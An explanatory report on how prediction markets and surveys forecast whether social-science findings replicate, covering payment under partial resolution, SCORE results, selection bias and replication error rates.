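Low odds of a check make this strategy attractive. A trader who buys shares at 40% and sells them at 50% turns 300 points into 375 (ignoring the effect of the trades on the price). The profit doesn't depend on whether anyone replicates the claim. The trader still has to invest the 375 points in something before the market closes, but can expect 25% more from that final bet. Someone who buys at 40% and waits for the result gets nothing unless the claim is one of the few selected.

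Traders who bet on other people's opinions can move a price quickly towards the consensus, but they add no information about whether the consensus is right. This should be less of a problem near the end of a round, when traders have little time left to resell and have to choose shares they are willing to hold.

De Menard's main complaint was that skilled traders couldn't build up their winnings. In an ideal market, he argued, informed traders gain more influence over time while "uninformed traders go broke". In Replication Markets, everyone started each round with 300 points. The team could hardly have based starting points on replication results, because there were none when the next round opened. It could have carried over trading profits, but that would have rewarded people for predicting prices.

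The newsletter's author also took part and won $809. He was enthusiastic at first but lost interest because "unipedal" seemed to be taking all the good opportunities. Each round opened with 300 claims at only three different prices, so whoever corrected the obvious errors first made the easiest profits. An automated trader has a clear advantage at this, and it can drive away people who might have contributed later.

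### How many claims paid out

The team paid the market prizes in November 2021, more than two years after the round 1 markets closed. *Forecasting Newsletter* reports a total of $142,000 for 121 resolved questions. Twelve of these were the round 0 questions, and 30 came from an extra round of 100 claims about COVID-19 papers. That leaves 79 of the original 3,000 claims, or 2.6%.

The total is larger than the registered plan implies. At $900 each, 79 claims come to $71,100, and the round 0 questions add $4,320. The remaining $66,580 would be about $2,200 for each COVID-19 claim. The newsletter gives only the total, so it is unclear whether those claims carried much larger prizes or the team raised its rates.

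A shortfall from 100 claims to 79 would not by itself affect the incentives if it affected all claims equally, but it may not have. According to Gordon's thesis, the pandemic had delayed the replications, and researchers were due to finish them in 2022, after the prizes had gone out. If the team settled the markets on the results it had by November 2021, a claim's chance of paying depended partly on how quickly someone could replicate it. Traders who favoured quick studies would then have gained an advantage unrelated to how well they judged research.

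### How accurate the forecasts were

Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, compare both teams' forecasts with the results of 37 replications, all large enough to have a good chance of detecting the original effect. The table gives each team's median result, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

| Measure | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
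|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 [0.72–0.82] | 0.76 [0.68–0.81] |
| Share of claims classified correctly | 73% [68–76%] | 68% [59–78%] |

An AUC of 0.76 means that if one claim replicated and another didn't, the forecasts had a 76% chance of ranking them correctly. The bracketed ranges seem to reflect the different methods each team used to turn its forecasts into scores. They are not confidence intervals, and they don't include the uncertainty from having only 37 outcomes.

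The teams' median results of 73% and 68% on 37 claims correspond to 27 and 25 correct, a difference of two claims. The Center for Open Science's press release appears to have switched the teams' best results. It lists 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets, but the ranges in the paper show 78% for repliCATS and 76% for Replication Markets.

Replication Markets did about as well as the earlier markets in which every claim was due for replication, but less well than hoped. A 2019 recruitment post, *Help forecast study replication in this social science*, said the project could beat 80%. By 2021 Twardy thought it had probably done worse than the earlier markets, and *Forecasting Newsletter* reported that repliCATS seemed to have won on preliminary results. The markets' final results were better than these two assessments suggested.

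The repliCATS project relied on discussion instead of trading. Its procedure, known as the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), has four steps:

1. Each person reads the paper and privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate of the chance that the claim will replicate.
2. The group sees everyone's estimates and reasons, and discusses them.
3. Each person privately gives a second set of estimates.
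4. The organisers combine the second estimates into one forecast.

More than 550 people had taken part by the end of the first phase, according to the repliCATS project's *SCORE program renewed for phase 2*. The repliCATS groups matched the markets' median AUC without trading shares in replication outcomes. This makes it hard to credit the payment design for the markets' accuracy, but the two teams differed in too many ways for the comparison to rule out an effect of the payments.

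### The COVID-19 round

The extra round allows a more direct comparison because its published results include the opening prices. Marcoci and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, report 29 high-power replications, of which 19 succeeded. Always predicting success would have been right for 66% of the claims.

| Forecast | Correct |
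|---|---|
| Opening market price, from the p-value | 76% |
| Closing market price | 69% |
| Average survey answer | 72% |
| Average of the top five people by surrogate score | 76% |
| repliCATS groups, experienced researchers | 64% |
| repliCATS groups, undergraduates | 66% |

The closing prices correctly predicted the outcomes of 20 claims. The opening prices, which were set to one of three values based on the p-value, correctly predicted 22. The difference could be luck, but this round provides no evidence that two weeks of trading added information beyond the p-value. Choosing forecasters by surrogate score produced only about one more correct prediction than averaging everyone.

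Marcoci and colleagues suggest that these claims were unusually hard to judge. The papers were preprints that hadn't been peer reviewed, and the replications took place at a different stage of the pandemic. A link between political views and social distancing might have been real in spring 2020 but disappeared a few months later.

Selection in this round wasn't random either, because researchers volunteered to replicate claims that suited their expertise and available time. They completed 35 of the 100, but six of those were too small to include in the analysis. A trader who could tell which studies would appeal to volunteers had a good reason to put points on them.

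### Whether traders guessed the selection

All these accuracy figures come from claims that researchers tried to replicate. If traders guessed which ones those would be and neglected the others, the prices of the unchecked claims are less reliable than those of the checked ones. Replication Markets registered two tests for this, hypotheses 22 and 23.

Hypothesis 22 relied on a survey question that asked forecasters in the first five rounds whether each claim was less likely than average, about as likely, or more likely to be chosen for direct replication. The team planned to compare their answers with the actual selection. In February 2020 it dropped the question and every test that used it, as part of the change to a broader definition of replication.

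Hypothesis 23 compares the number of shares traders held at market close in claims that were later checked with the number they held in claims that were not. It stayed in the plan, but Gordon couldn't test it in the thesis because the replications were delayed. The abstract of Mody and colleagues' paper gives no result for it either.

The first test would have been more informative because the survey answers directly record whether traders expected a replication. Traders may hold more shares in a simple experiment because they expect someone to replicate it or because it is easier to judge, and we can't tell which from the number of shares. The team had already collected survey answers for five rounds when it dropped the test. The Center for Open Science's *SCORE* pages now link to a searchable registry of the studies that researchers tested, so anyone with the survey and trading records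 could still run both comparisons.

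## Experiments on which claims to check and which to pay for

Traders in Replication Markets had to guess which claims researchers would check. In a later market, described in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues announced the rule for choosing them in advance. In November 2021, 162 social scientists, all with a PhD or studying for one, traded on 41 experiments. The experiments were all run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and published in the journal *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018.

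Prices determined most of the studies chosen for replication, so this was a decision market. Traders knew that after two weeks of trading, researchers would replicate the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and a random 2 of the 17 in between. As in SCORE, a replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The replications had 1,018 participants on average, 3.5 times as many as the original studies.

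| Group | Average closing price | Successful replications |
|---|---|---|
| 12 highest-priced studies | 87% | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| 2 random studies | about 63% | 0 of 2 |
| 12 lowest-priced studies | 30% | 4 of 12 (33%) |

In the highest and lowest groups, average prices were close to the actual replication rates. If the top 12 count as predicted successes and the bottom 12 as predicted failures, the market was right on 18 of 24, or 75%. But the groups were small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 52% to 98% for the top group and from 10% to 65% for the bottom group.

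This test was also easier than most because the rule left out most studies with prices near 50%, which are the hardest to predict. Holzmeister and colleagues chose studies with extreme prices to make a link between prices and results easier to detect. They expected a correlation of 0.67 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) but found 0.51, which they call suggestive evidence.

The result also depends on the definition of success. Another criterion is whether the new effect size is statistically compatible with the original one. By that standard, six of the top 12 studies failed, compared with only three of the bottom 12. A small original study gives an imprecise estimate, so even a much weaker new result may be compatible with it. A funder who cared about effect sizes would have learned little from the traders' prices, although the traders were not forecasting this outcome.

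### What the traders earned

Each trader started with 100 tokens, worth $50. A correct share paid one token if the study was among the 12 highest-priced or the 12 lowest-priced. A correct share in either of the two randomly chosen studies paid 8.5 tokens. Shares in the other 15 studies paid nothing, and traders got no refund.

The 8.5 comes from inverse-probability payment. Each of the 17 middle-ranked studies had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, or about 12%, and 1 divided by 2/17 is 8.5. For a trader who believes a study has a 70% chance of replicating, a "yes" share is worth the same in either case:

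- If the study is in the top or bottom 12, the share is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 tokens.
- If it is in the middle, the share is worth 2/17 × 0.7 × 8.5 = 0.7 tokens.

Holzmeister and colleagues therefore paid exactly what the theory requires. If they had paid only one token on the randomly selected studies, a share in a middle-ranked study would have been worth about 0.08 tokens. Traders would then have had a strong reason to push the prices of the studies they had bet on up or down until those studies were certain to be checked.

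The correct payment removes this temptation only for people who don't mind risk. Suppose a trader holds 30 "yes" shares in a study priced at 70%, just outside the top 12, and thinks the price is right. The trader could leave it alone, or buy another 25 shares for about 18 tokens, which would raise the price to 75% and move the study into the top 12:

| Choice | Chance of a payout | Size of payout | Average payout, less the cost of new shares |
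|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the price at 70% | 8% | 255 tokens | 21.0 tokens |
| Push the price to 75% | 70% | 55 tokens | 20.4 tokens |

Pushing the price costs the trader 0.6 tokens on average, or about 32 cents, but raises their chance of winning from 8% to 70%. Many people would take that deal, which would leave the study's price five points too high.

If many traders had done this, prices would have been too extreme. The top group's prices implied 10.4 successful replications and there were 10, while the bottom group's implied 3.6 and there were 4. Both groups' prices were slightly too extreme, but each total was off by less than half a study, which could easily be chance.

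The project shows that traders can rank studies fairly well under a correctly designed decision market. It had no second market with different payments, so it does not show that they would have done worse without the 8.5 multiplier.

### What two random checks can and cannot do

Two random checks gave every study some chance of selection, but were far too few to measure how well the middle-ranked studies replicate. Of the 26 replications, 14 (54%) succeeded. Studies with extreme prices are heavily overrepresented among those 26, so 54% isn't an estimate of the rate for all 41 studies.

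The estimate of the rate for all 41 has to count each randomly chosen study as 8.5 middle-ranked ones. Since both failed, the estimate is 14 out of 41, or 34%. If one had succeeded, it would have been 55%, and if both had, 76%. Two studies at these prices would both fail about one time in seven, so their failure is only weak evidence about the other 15.

Other selection rules would need different payments. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that a funder looking for false findings could replicate the studies with the lowest prices and at least one other chosen at random. If the funder replicated 12 low-priced studies and one chosen at random from the remaining 29, a correct share in the randomly chosen study would have to pay 29 tokens. They also suggest choosing studies with prices near 50%, where a replication would resolve the most uncertainty.

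A funder might not need a market to make the choice. In a survey before trading began, the traders estimated each study's chance of replicating, and they weren't paid for accuracy. Their average estimates correlated at 0.48 with the results, compared with 0.51 for the market, and had a Brier score of 0.202, compared with 0.188 for the market. A survey is also cheaper to run and needs no payments tied to the draw. However, these respondents knew they were about to bet on the same studies, which may have made them more careful than ordinary survey respondents.

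### Beginners, experienced forecasters and traders

Participants in the COVID-19 round of SCORE differed in experience and rewards. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes two sets of participants, one experienced and one of beginners, who followed the repliCATS procedure in groups of four to six, forecasting once before discussion and once after. The experienced participants were mostly graduate students and early-career researchers. The beginners were undergraduates at a US university. On a quiz about statistics and research practices, the beginners scored 6.6 out of 22 and the experienced group scored 11.9.

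| Forecasters | Reward | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 experienced participants | $200 for ten claims | 69% | 64% |
| 88 beginners | Extra course credit | 59% | 66% |

The closing market prices were right on 69% of the same 29 claims. Of the three sets of forecasters, only the traders had pay that depended on accuracy, but they beat the experienced groups by about one and a half claims. They also used a different method and had forecast replications before, so the small difference can't be attributed to their pay.

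Discussion helped the beginners and slightly hurt the experienced groups. One possible reason is that the forecasters answered a question about new data, but 13 of the 29 replications used existing data. After discussion, the experienced groups were right on 72% of the replications with new data but only 54% of those with existing data. Rewarding accuracy would have penalised some of these groups for answering the question as written.

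Across all 100 claims, the experienced groups' forecasts correlated at 0.68 with the market prices, while the beginners' correlated at only 0.35. If the organisers had paid people for agreeing with the market, the experienced groups would probably have earned more than the beginners, although they were no more accurate on the claims that researchers checked. Peer comparison can also reward experienced people who are no more accurate, when it treats their agreement with each other as a sign of knowledge.

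This market's payment rule was closer to the theory than the rule in the ten main rounds. The organisers cancelled bets on unchecked claims and scaled up the payoffs on checked ones. But volunteers chose which claims to replicate, so nobody knew how likely each claim was to be chosen. A multiplier that was right on average would still have overpaid bets on the claims volunteers were more likely to choose and underpaid bets on the rest.

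### Paying for one random decision in the laboratory

Economists have a similar problem when a participant makes many decisions in one session. Charness, Gneezy and Halladay (2016), in *Experimental methods*, compare paying for every decision with paying for only some of them at higher stakes. Paying for a randomly chosen decision can prevent people from hedging one choice against another, or from changing their behaviour after an early win. According to a library record's summary of its highlights, the review also describes paying only some participants, and concludes that paying for a subset of choices seems useful in most cases.

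Paying on a random tenth of the claims resembles partial resolution because it reduces the number of checks. Paying a random tenth of the forecasters would reduce only the number of payments, because the organiser would still need a result for every claim those people had forecast.

Economics experiments vary widely in which tasks they pay for. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2014), in *Incentives in Experiments*, counted the payment schemes in 59 experiments published in 2011. Of the 34 with more than one task, 20 paid for all of them, 8 paid for one chosen at random and 4 paid for several chosen at random. Most of the papers didn't discuss how their scheme might affect people's choices.

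Paying participants for every task can lead them to choose a good bundle instead of the option they prefer in each task. A person who would rather have an apple than a left shoe, and a banana than a right shoe, may choose both shoes if they can keep everything they choose. In a financial example from Ohio State University's account of the work, someone who dislikes risk might prefer a safe treasury bill to any single stock, but choose the stock every time when many choices count, because a collection of stocks may be fairly safe.

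If only one random decision counts, participants receive what they chose in that decision rather than a bundle of prizes from several, so they do best by choosing the option they prefer in every task. This argument assumes monotonicity, which means that replacing one possible prize in a lottery with a prize the person likes better does not make the lottery less attractive to them. Azrieli and colleagues prove that if an experimenter can assume only monotonicity, paying for one random decision is essentially the only scheme that gives participants this incentive.

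The same reasoning applies when a draw may pay nothing, because that outcome doesn't depend on the reports. However, partial resolution can pay one person for several claims at once, which makes bundles possible again. Suppose two claims will either both hold up or both fail. If both can pay, the forecaster has twice as much at stake, and a forecaster who dislikes risk will move both reports closer to 50% than if only one could pay.

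This is rarely a problem for people who forecast only a few claims. With 10 claims and a 1 in 30 chance of a check on each, a forecaster has about a 25% chance that exactly one resolves and a 4% chance that two or more do. With 100 claims, several would usually resolve. Paying each forecaster on only one resolved claim, drawn at random, would avoid the bundle but would make the payment riskier.

Paying for one decision removes distortions between decisions, but it doesn't stop cautious forecasters from moving each report towards 50%.

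### Do people treat the draw as the theory assumes?

The argument for paying on one random decision can fail if people consider all their decisions together. *Randomize at your own Risk* tests this with people who dislike ambiguity (bets with unknown odds). About half of them treated all their choices as one combined problem, and the other half considered each choice separately.

A forecaster who considers their bets together can use the random choice of which one pays as a hedge. Suppose they have no idea whether findings in a certain field tend to replicate, but know that two claims in it will either both replicate or both fail. If they bet on success for one and failure for the other, they will win exactly one of the bets. If the organiser then picks one of the two claims at random for payment, the forecaster has a 50% chance of winning, however often findings in the field replicate. Because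 these odds are known, the forecaster may place bets they would have refused individually.

This result is a reason for caution about related claims from unfamiliar fields, but we can't tell from the experiment how large any effect on replication forecasts would be. The participants made choices designed to reveal their attitude to ambiguity, whereas a forecaster usually has some evidence about each claim and may not know which claims depend on one another.

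Another question is how people respond to the larger payments that compensate for a small chance of selection. *Pay One or Pay All* notes that researchers had adopted random payment without showing whether people act as if the stated amounts were at stake or mentally scale them down to allow for the draw. If the organiser multiplies a $125 payment by 30 to offset a 1 in 30 chance of selection, the cautious forecaster in the earlier example reports a 70% belief as 57% when responding to the stated amount, but close to 69% when scaling it down.

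The steak auctions suggest that people respond to the stated amount, since bids were no different when only one in ten or one in a hundred counted. If forecasters behave the same way, a small chance of payment may not discourage them, but a large multiplier could make cautious people hide how confident they are.

These experiments support using random payment to get honest answers, but they don't show how much an organiser should offer people for the effort of reading papers. A laboratory participant usually spends a short time on each choice and learns the result of the draw before going home. A forecaster may need half an hour to read a paper, wait a year for the replications, and then find that none of their claims was in the sample.

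### Trading when every claim resolves

If low odds of payment discourage people, markets with partial resolution should have less trading than markets in which every claim resolves. Gordon and colleagues' pooled data on 103 findings provide a baseline of 76 trades per finding on average, with a range of 26 to 193. About 90% of the eventual improvement in accuracy came within the first 69 trades.

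The pooled markets were more reliable when they predicted failure than when they predicted success. They predicted failure for 31 findings, and only 3 of those replicated. They predicted success for the other 72, and 25 of those failed. Some of the failed replications may have missed real effects, because two of the four projects had less chance of detecting effects smaller than originally reported.

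Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of replication results in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*. Students at the University of Hong Kong tried to replicate 28 well-known findings about social psychology and decision making, and traders received $50 each to bet on the results. The market predicted 18 of the 28 results correctly (64%), as did a survey of the same people. Since 16 of the findings replicated, predicting success every time would have been right 57% of the time.

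More trading did not lead to better forecasts in this project. The first round of 12 studies averaged 95 trades per study, and prices had almost no correlation with the results (0.08). The second round of 16 studies averaged 68 trades per study, and the correlation was 0.56. With so few studies in each round, the difference may be due to chance.

The table compares these projects with the two markets that used partial resolution. For Replication Markets, the trading figure comes from the first round, which had 1,729 trades on about 300 claims:

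| Markets | Claims that resolved | Average trades per claim | Claims predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pooled projects | All 103 | 76 | 73% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | All 28 | 80 | 64% |
| Holzmeister and colleagues | 26 of 41 | 108 | 75% of the 24 highest- and lowest-priced |
| Replication Markets | 79 of 3,000 | 6 | 73% of 37 claims |

Replication Markets had less than a tenth as much trading per claim as the pooled projects. The low odds of a check may not explain the difference, because the market with the most trading per claim also used partial resolution. Traders there knew that bets on about a third of the studies would never pay out, and they still made an average of 108 trades per study.

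The number of claims explains much of the gap. Replication Markets had about 19 times fewer trades per claim than Holzmeister and colleagues' market because it had about 7.3 times as many claims and about 2.6 times fewer trades in total (7.3 × 2.6 ≈ 19). A market with 300 claims would be thinly traded even if every claim were certain to resolve.

Replication Markets also planned a smaller prize pool per claim, at $30, compared with starting funds of about $200 per claim in both Holzmeister and colleagues' market and the Hong Kong project. The amounts per trader were much closer, at about $41 in Replication Markets and $50 in each of the other two.

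The remaining difference is that Holzmeister and colleagues' traders made 27 trades each, while those in the first round of Replication Markets made 8. One reason could be that claims in Replication Markets were less likely to be checked. Another could be that Replication Markets based its opening prices on each study's p-value instead of starting them all at 50%, so traders had fewer obvious errors to correct.

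The opening prices also make accuracy hard to compare. Among the 103 pooled findings, 74% of those with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the others. A market whose opening prices reflect p-values can therefore be fairly accurate without any trading. Replication Markets matched the pooled projects' 73% accuracy with so few trades, but this doesn't show that its traders worked just as hard or that a low chance of being checked does no harm.

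Forecasters in the pooled projects also had more information, because they could read a plan for each replication, or at least its protocol, before trading. Holzmeister and colleagues prepared such a plan for all 41 of their studies, including the 15 that nobody replicated. Preparing plans for 3,000 claims would have taken much of the labour that partial resolution is meant to save. Some loss of accuracy might therefore occur because the checks are less well defined, even if traders responded perfectly to the payments.

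Across the four pooled projects, where every claim resolved, accuracy ranged from 61% for experimental economics to 86% for social science papers in *Nature* and *Science*. The projects differed in subjects, traders and replication methods, so an effect of partial resolution would have to be very large to detect amid this variation.

A direct test would randomly assign forecasters to different payment rules on the same claims. One group could earn money on every claim, a second on a random one in 30 at 30 times the rate, and a third on a random one in 30 at the normal rate. If researchers were going to replicate all the claims anyway, the organiser could measure each group's accuracy on the full set, including the unpaid ones.

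Even after the replications are done, accuracy might not reveal a small difference between groups of forecasters. In the pooled data, market forecasts were correct for 73% of the 103 findings and survey forecasts for 66%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The organiser could also record how long each forecaster spends reading. This would show, before any replications are done, whether a low chance of payment reduces effort.

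## Claims that cannot be checked, and checks that err

The payment rules above assume that the organiser can check any claim the draw selects, and that the check shows whether the claim is true. Neither assumption held in SCORE, where researchers could replicate only some of the sampled papers and a completed replication could still give the wrong answer.

### From 3,900 papers to 164

The SCORE programme started with a stratified random sample of 3,900 papers. The organisers drew 600 at random as candidates for replication in the first phase, and added 900 more in a second phase without a further draw. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that "random sampling is lost" at the next step, when the organisers had to find researchers with the expertise, equipment and time to repeat each study.

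| Field | Candidate papers | Replications started | Replications completed | Share of candidates completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 294 | 46 | 36 | 12% |
| Economics | 255 | 27 | 24 | 9% |
| Education | 172 | 14 | 13 | 8% |
| Political science | 212 | 18 | 15 | 7% |
| Psychology | 369 | 65 | 58 | 16% |
| Sociology | 198 | 28 | 18 | 9% |
| All | 1,500 | 198 | 164 | 11% |

A psychology paper was more than twice as likely to get a completed replication as a political science paper. The difference between phases was larger. Researchers completed replications for 23% of the first 600 candidate papers and 3% of the other 900. Most candidates dropped out before any team began drafting a research plan. Teams reached that point with only 198 papers and later dropped 34 of them.

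The uneven mix of fields barely changed SCORE's overall result. If each field's replication rate is weighted by its share of the 1,500 candidates, the estimate moves from 49.3% to 49.9%. But this adjustment can't correct for differences within a field. Psychologists can repeat a short online experiment far more easily than a study that needs a brain scanner, and the two kinds may not replicate equally often. Tyner and colleagues say it is easy to think of reasons why expensive research would be more or less replicable than cheap research. Replications that collected new data succeeded about as often as those that used existing data (48% and 51%), which is mildly reassuring, but both figures cover only studies for which someone was able to carry out a replication.

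Abandoned replications can also distort forecasts. Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true, and teams finish 90% of replications of true claims but only 70% of replications of false ones, perhaps because authors with weak results are slower to send their materials. The team then has a 63% chance of finishing a replication of a true claim and a 21% chance of finishing one of a false claim. If the organiser refunds bets on unfinished replications, a forecaster should report 63 / (63 + 21), or 75%, rather than 70%.

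### Papers without data

Reproduction takes less work than replication because it needs no new data, but it does need the original data. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 of SCORE's papers. For 144 papers (24%), the data were public or were supplied on request. For another 38, the team could rebuild the dataset from original sources such as census records. Analysts eventually assessed 143 papers.

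A forecaster could have predicted much of this from the journal's name. Miske and colleagues found data for 54% of papers in political science and 39% in economics, but only 3% in education. Rates also varied widely within fields. In political science, the rate was 5% for public administration and 69% for the rest. In economics, it was 10% for finance and 51% for the rest.

A claim that everyone knows cannot be checked has a selection probability of zero, so no payment rule can make honesty strictly best on it. If forecasters only suspect that a claim can't be checked, the incentive weakens. Suppose an organiser draws 5% of claims but can get data for only 24% of those. The real chance of a check is then 1.2%, and a forecaster who can't tell which papers have data needs about four times the promised payment to make reading worthwhile. A forecaster who can tell will read the papers with data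 and guess on the rest.

Papers that analysts can check may also be better than the others. The Center for Open Science reports that 91% of papers were at least approximately reproducible when their authors shared data and code, compared with 38% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset. Careful researchers may be more willing to share, but rebuilding a dataset is also harder than running someone else's code, so some of the 62% that failed may have been correct.

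The organiser needs to set a rule for missing data before forecasting begins, because the rule can greatly change the answer. In *Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018*, Minocher, Atmaca and colleagues (2021) could recover data for 30% of 560 papers, and the recovery rate halved with every six years since publication. They estimate that results matched the published ones 96% of the time when they had usable data and a clear description of the analysis. Across all the papers, they could recover the data and reproduce the results for only 23%. A forecaster who knew this literature well might therefore report 96% if papers that can't be checked are excluded, and 23% if they count as failures.

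Counting missing data as a failure gives every claim a possible result, which restores the incentive. However, forecasters could then do well by predicting who shares data, without looking at the analysis. An organiser could avoid this by asking separately whether a checker will be able to get the data and whether the result will reproduce if they can. The first question takes little enough work to settle that it can be checked for a large sample. Bets on the second would be refunded when the data can't be found, so forecasters would still have no reason to think carefully about papers whose data are certainly lost.

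The alternative is to find out first which claims can be checked, and collect forecasts only on those. Every forecast then has a chance of being tested, but the programme learns nothing about the claims it left out.

### How often a replication gets it wrong

A replication can fail even though the original finding is true. According to Tyner and colleagues, this can happen because of bad luck in sampling, mistakes in carrying out the study, or differences from the original that nobody realised were important. Their example is a 2009 study of political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on why the original effect occurred. A replication can also succeed when the original conclusion is wrong, because both studies may use the same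 faulty measure.

Bad luck in sampling is the easiest of these errors to calculate. SCORE's replications seemed to have little to fear from it, since their median statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists) was 99.6%. But that figure assumes that the true effect was as large as the original study reported. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and only 0.10 in the replications. A standard power calculation shows how much this matters. The sample sizes in the first, second and fourth rows are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile for SCORE's replications:

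| Sample size of the replication | Chance of missing a true correlation of 0.3 | Chance of missing a true correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 215 | under 1% | 69% |
| 556 | under 1% | 35% |
| 780 | under 1% | 20% |
| 2,231 | under 1% | under 1% |

van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, studied this problem for seven of the methods that researchers use to decide whether a replication succeeded. They assumed a statistically significant original study, combined 100 possible original results with 100 possible replication results, and counted how often each method gave the right answer. They repeated this for effects and sample sizes typical of SCORE. Their conclusion is that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to settle the matter, especially when the true effect is small or zero.

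The usual criterion for a successful replication, a significant result in the same direction as the original, did well for correlations of 0.3 and above. For a true correlation of 0.1, it required a replication with about 2,231 participants. The criterion's errors are mostly failures to detect real effects, because a replication has only a 2.5% chance of finding a significant result in the original direction when the effect doesn't exist.

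Some of the other methods have worse problems. One counts a replication as successful if the original effect lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval. A large replication has a narrow interval, which can easily exclude an imprecise original estimate even if both studies measured the same true effect. Van Aert and colleagues advise against this method, which produced the lowest of SCORE's 13 success rates. The highest came from pooling each replication with its original study, which favors success because the original studies were all positive. The wide range of rates in SCORE therefore overstates how much well-chosen criteria would disagree.

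Attempts to reproduce results can also fail when the results are reproducible. Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues tried to reproduce 25 articles from the journal *Psychological Science* that had earned badges for open data. At first, 16 had at least one number that was off by more than 10%, but 6 of these turned out to be reproducible after the original authors helped. The first attempt had therefore failed 6 of the 15 articles (40%) that were reproducible in the end. An organiser who settles bets on a first attempt should expect many such errors, and could reduce them by letting authors respond before anyone is paid.

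### Different checks, different verdicts

*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, by Abatayo and colleagues, gives little evidence that reproduction and replication differ only in difficulty, or that an organiser could use cheap reproductions to find out which claims would replicate. Papers in SCORE passed approximate reproduction more often than replication, but the three correlations between reproduction, robustness and replication were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The correlation between reproduction and robustness is probably inaccurate, because researchers chose claims for robustness tests partly because those claims had been successfully reproduced. Education had the highest replication rate of any field (63%) and the lowest reproduction rate (25%), although both estimates are very uncertain.

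Starting the same kind of check from a different point can also change the result. The Institute for Replication organised 67 reproduction reports on 64 articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report the results:

| Starting point | Fully reproducible | Partly reproducible | Not reproducible |
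|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' final dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| The raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

Starting from the raw data means repeating the cleaning, exclusions and calculations that produced the final dataset. Raw data were fully available for only 46% of the articles, so many of the failures in the second row may be due to missing files rather than wrong results. Teams could fully reproduce 87.5% of articles from the final data when the instructions were clear, but only about half when they were unclear or missing. Brodeur and colleagues caution that the groups were small and that clear instructions may just be a sign of better-organised research.

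The verdict of a robustness test depends on who does the analysis. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), by Aczel and colleagues, reports that 24% of SCORE's reanalyses found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite effect, which together make up the 26% that did not reach the original conclusion. If each analyst independently had a 74% chance of agreeing with the original conclusion, a claim would have a 74% chance of passing with one analyst, 89% with a majority vote of five, and 22% if all five had to agree.

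### Forecasting a verdict that may be wrong

Suppose a check has a 20% false-failure rate, about the same as a replication with 780 participants when the true correlation is 0.1. A forecaster is certain that a claim is true. The check will still say that it fails one time in five, so these are the expected Brier scores:

| Report | Score if the verdict is "holds up" (80% likely) | Score if the verdict is "fails" (20% likely) | Expected score |
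|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The forecaster does best by reporting 0.8, despite having no doubt about the claim. For someone who believes that the claim has a probability p of being true, the best report is

p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀,

where e₁ is now the check's false-failure rate and e₀ its false-success rate. With e₁ at 20% and e₀ at 2.5%, a belief of 70% becomes a report of about 57%.

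If every check has the same error rates, the errors lower most forecasts but leave the claims in the right order. Unequal error rates can reverse the order. Suppose a forecaster gives claim A a 90% chance of being true and claim B a 70% chance. If A is true, its effect is small and the replication has a 35% chance of missing it. If B is true, its effect is large and the replication has a 1% chance of missing it. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting 59% for A and 70% for B.

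Errors also make careful reading less profitable. In the earlier example, where reading a paper moved a forecaster's belief by 20 points, the organiser had to pay $3,750 per unit of score. With a 20% false-failure rate and no false successes, the same reading moves the chance of a "holds up" verdict by only 16 points, so the organiser would have to pay about $5,860.

### Paying for the verdict or for the truth

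The organiser can accept that forecasts are about the verdict, as Replication Markets did. Liu and colleagues asked for separate forecasts about replications with new data and with existing data. Anyone who wants the probability that a claim is true can convert a report r afterwards:

p = (r − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

With the error rates above, a report of 57% converts back to a belief of about 70%.

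The other option is to reward forecasts of whether the claim is true, by correcting each score for the check's known error rates, as surrogate scores do. Forecasters then earn the most by reporting their honest beliefs about the claim, but only if they and the organiser agree about the error rates. Suppose the organiser assumes a 20% false-failure rate for every claim. A forecaster who is certain that a claim is true, but thinks the replication has a 35% chance of missing the effect, would do best to report 81%. Another forecaster, who gives a different claim an 80% chance of being true and thinks the replication would miss a real effect only 1% of the time, would do best to report almost 100%.

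Both options require error rates for each claim, and nobody knows these exactly. The chance of missing an effect depends on its true size, which the replication is meant to measure, and there is no formula for the chance that a team misunderstood the original procedure. It also isn't always clear what would make a claim true. A correlation of 0.1 supports a claim that two things are related, but not a claim that the correlation is 0.25.

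Paying for the verdict is usually safer because, if the estimated error rates turn out to be wrong, someone can redo the conversion with better ones. If the payment rule itself relied on the wrong rates, forecasters will already have adjusted their reports to it, and the organiser may not be able to tell by how much.

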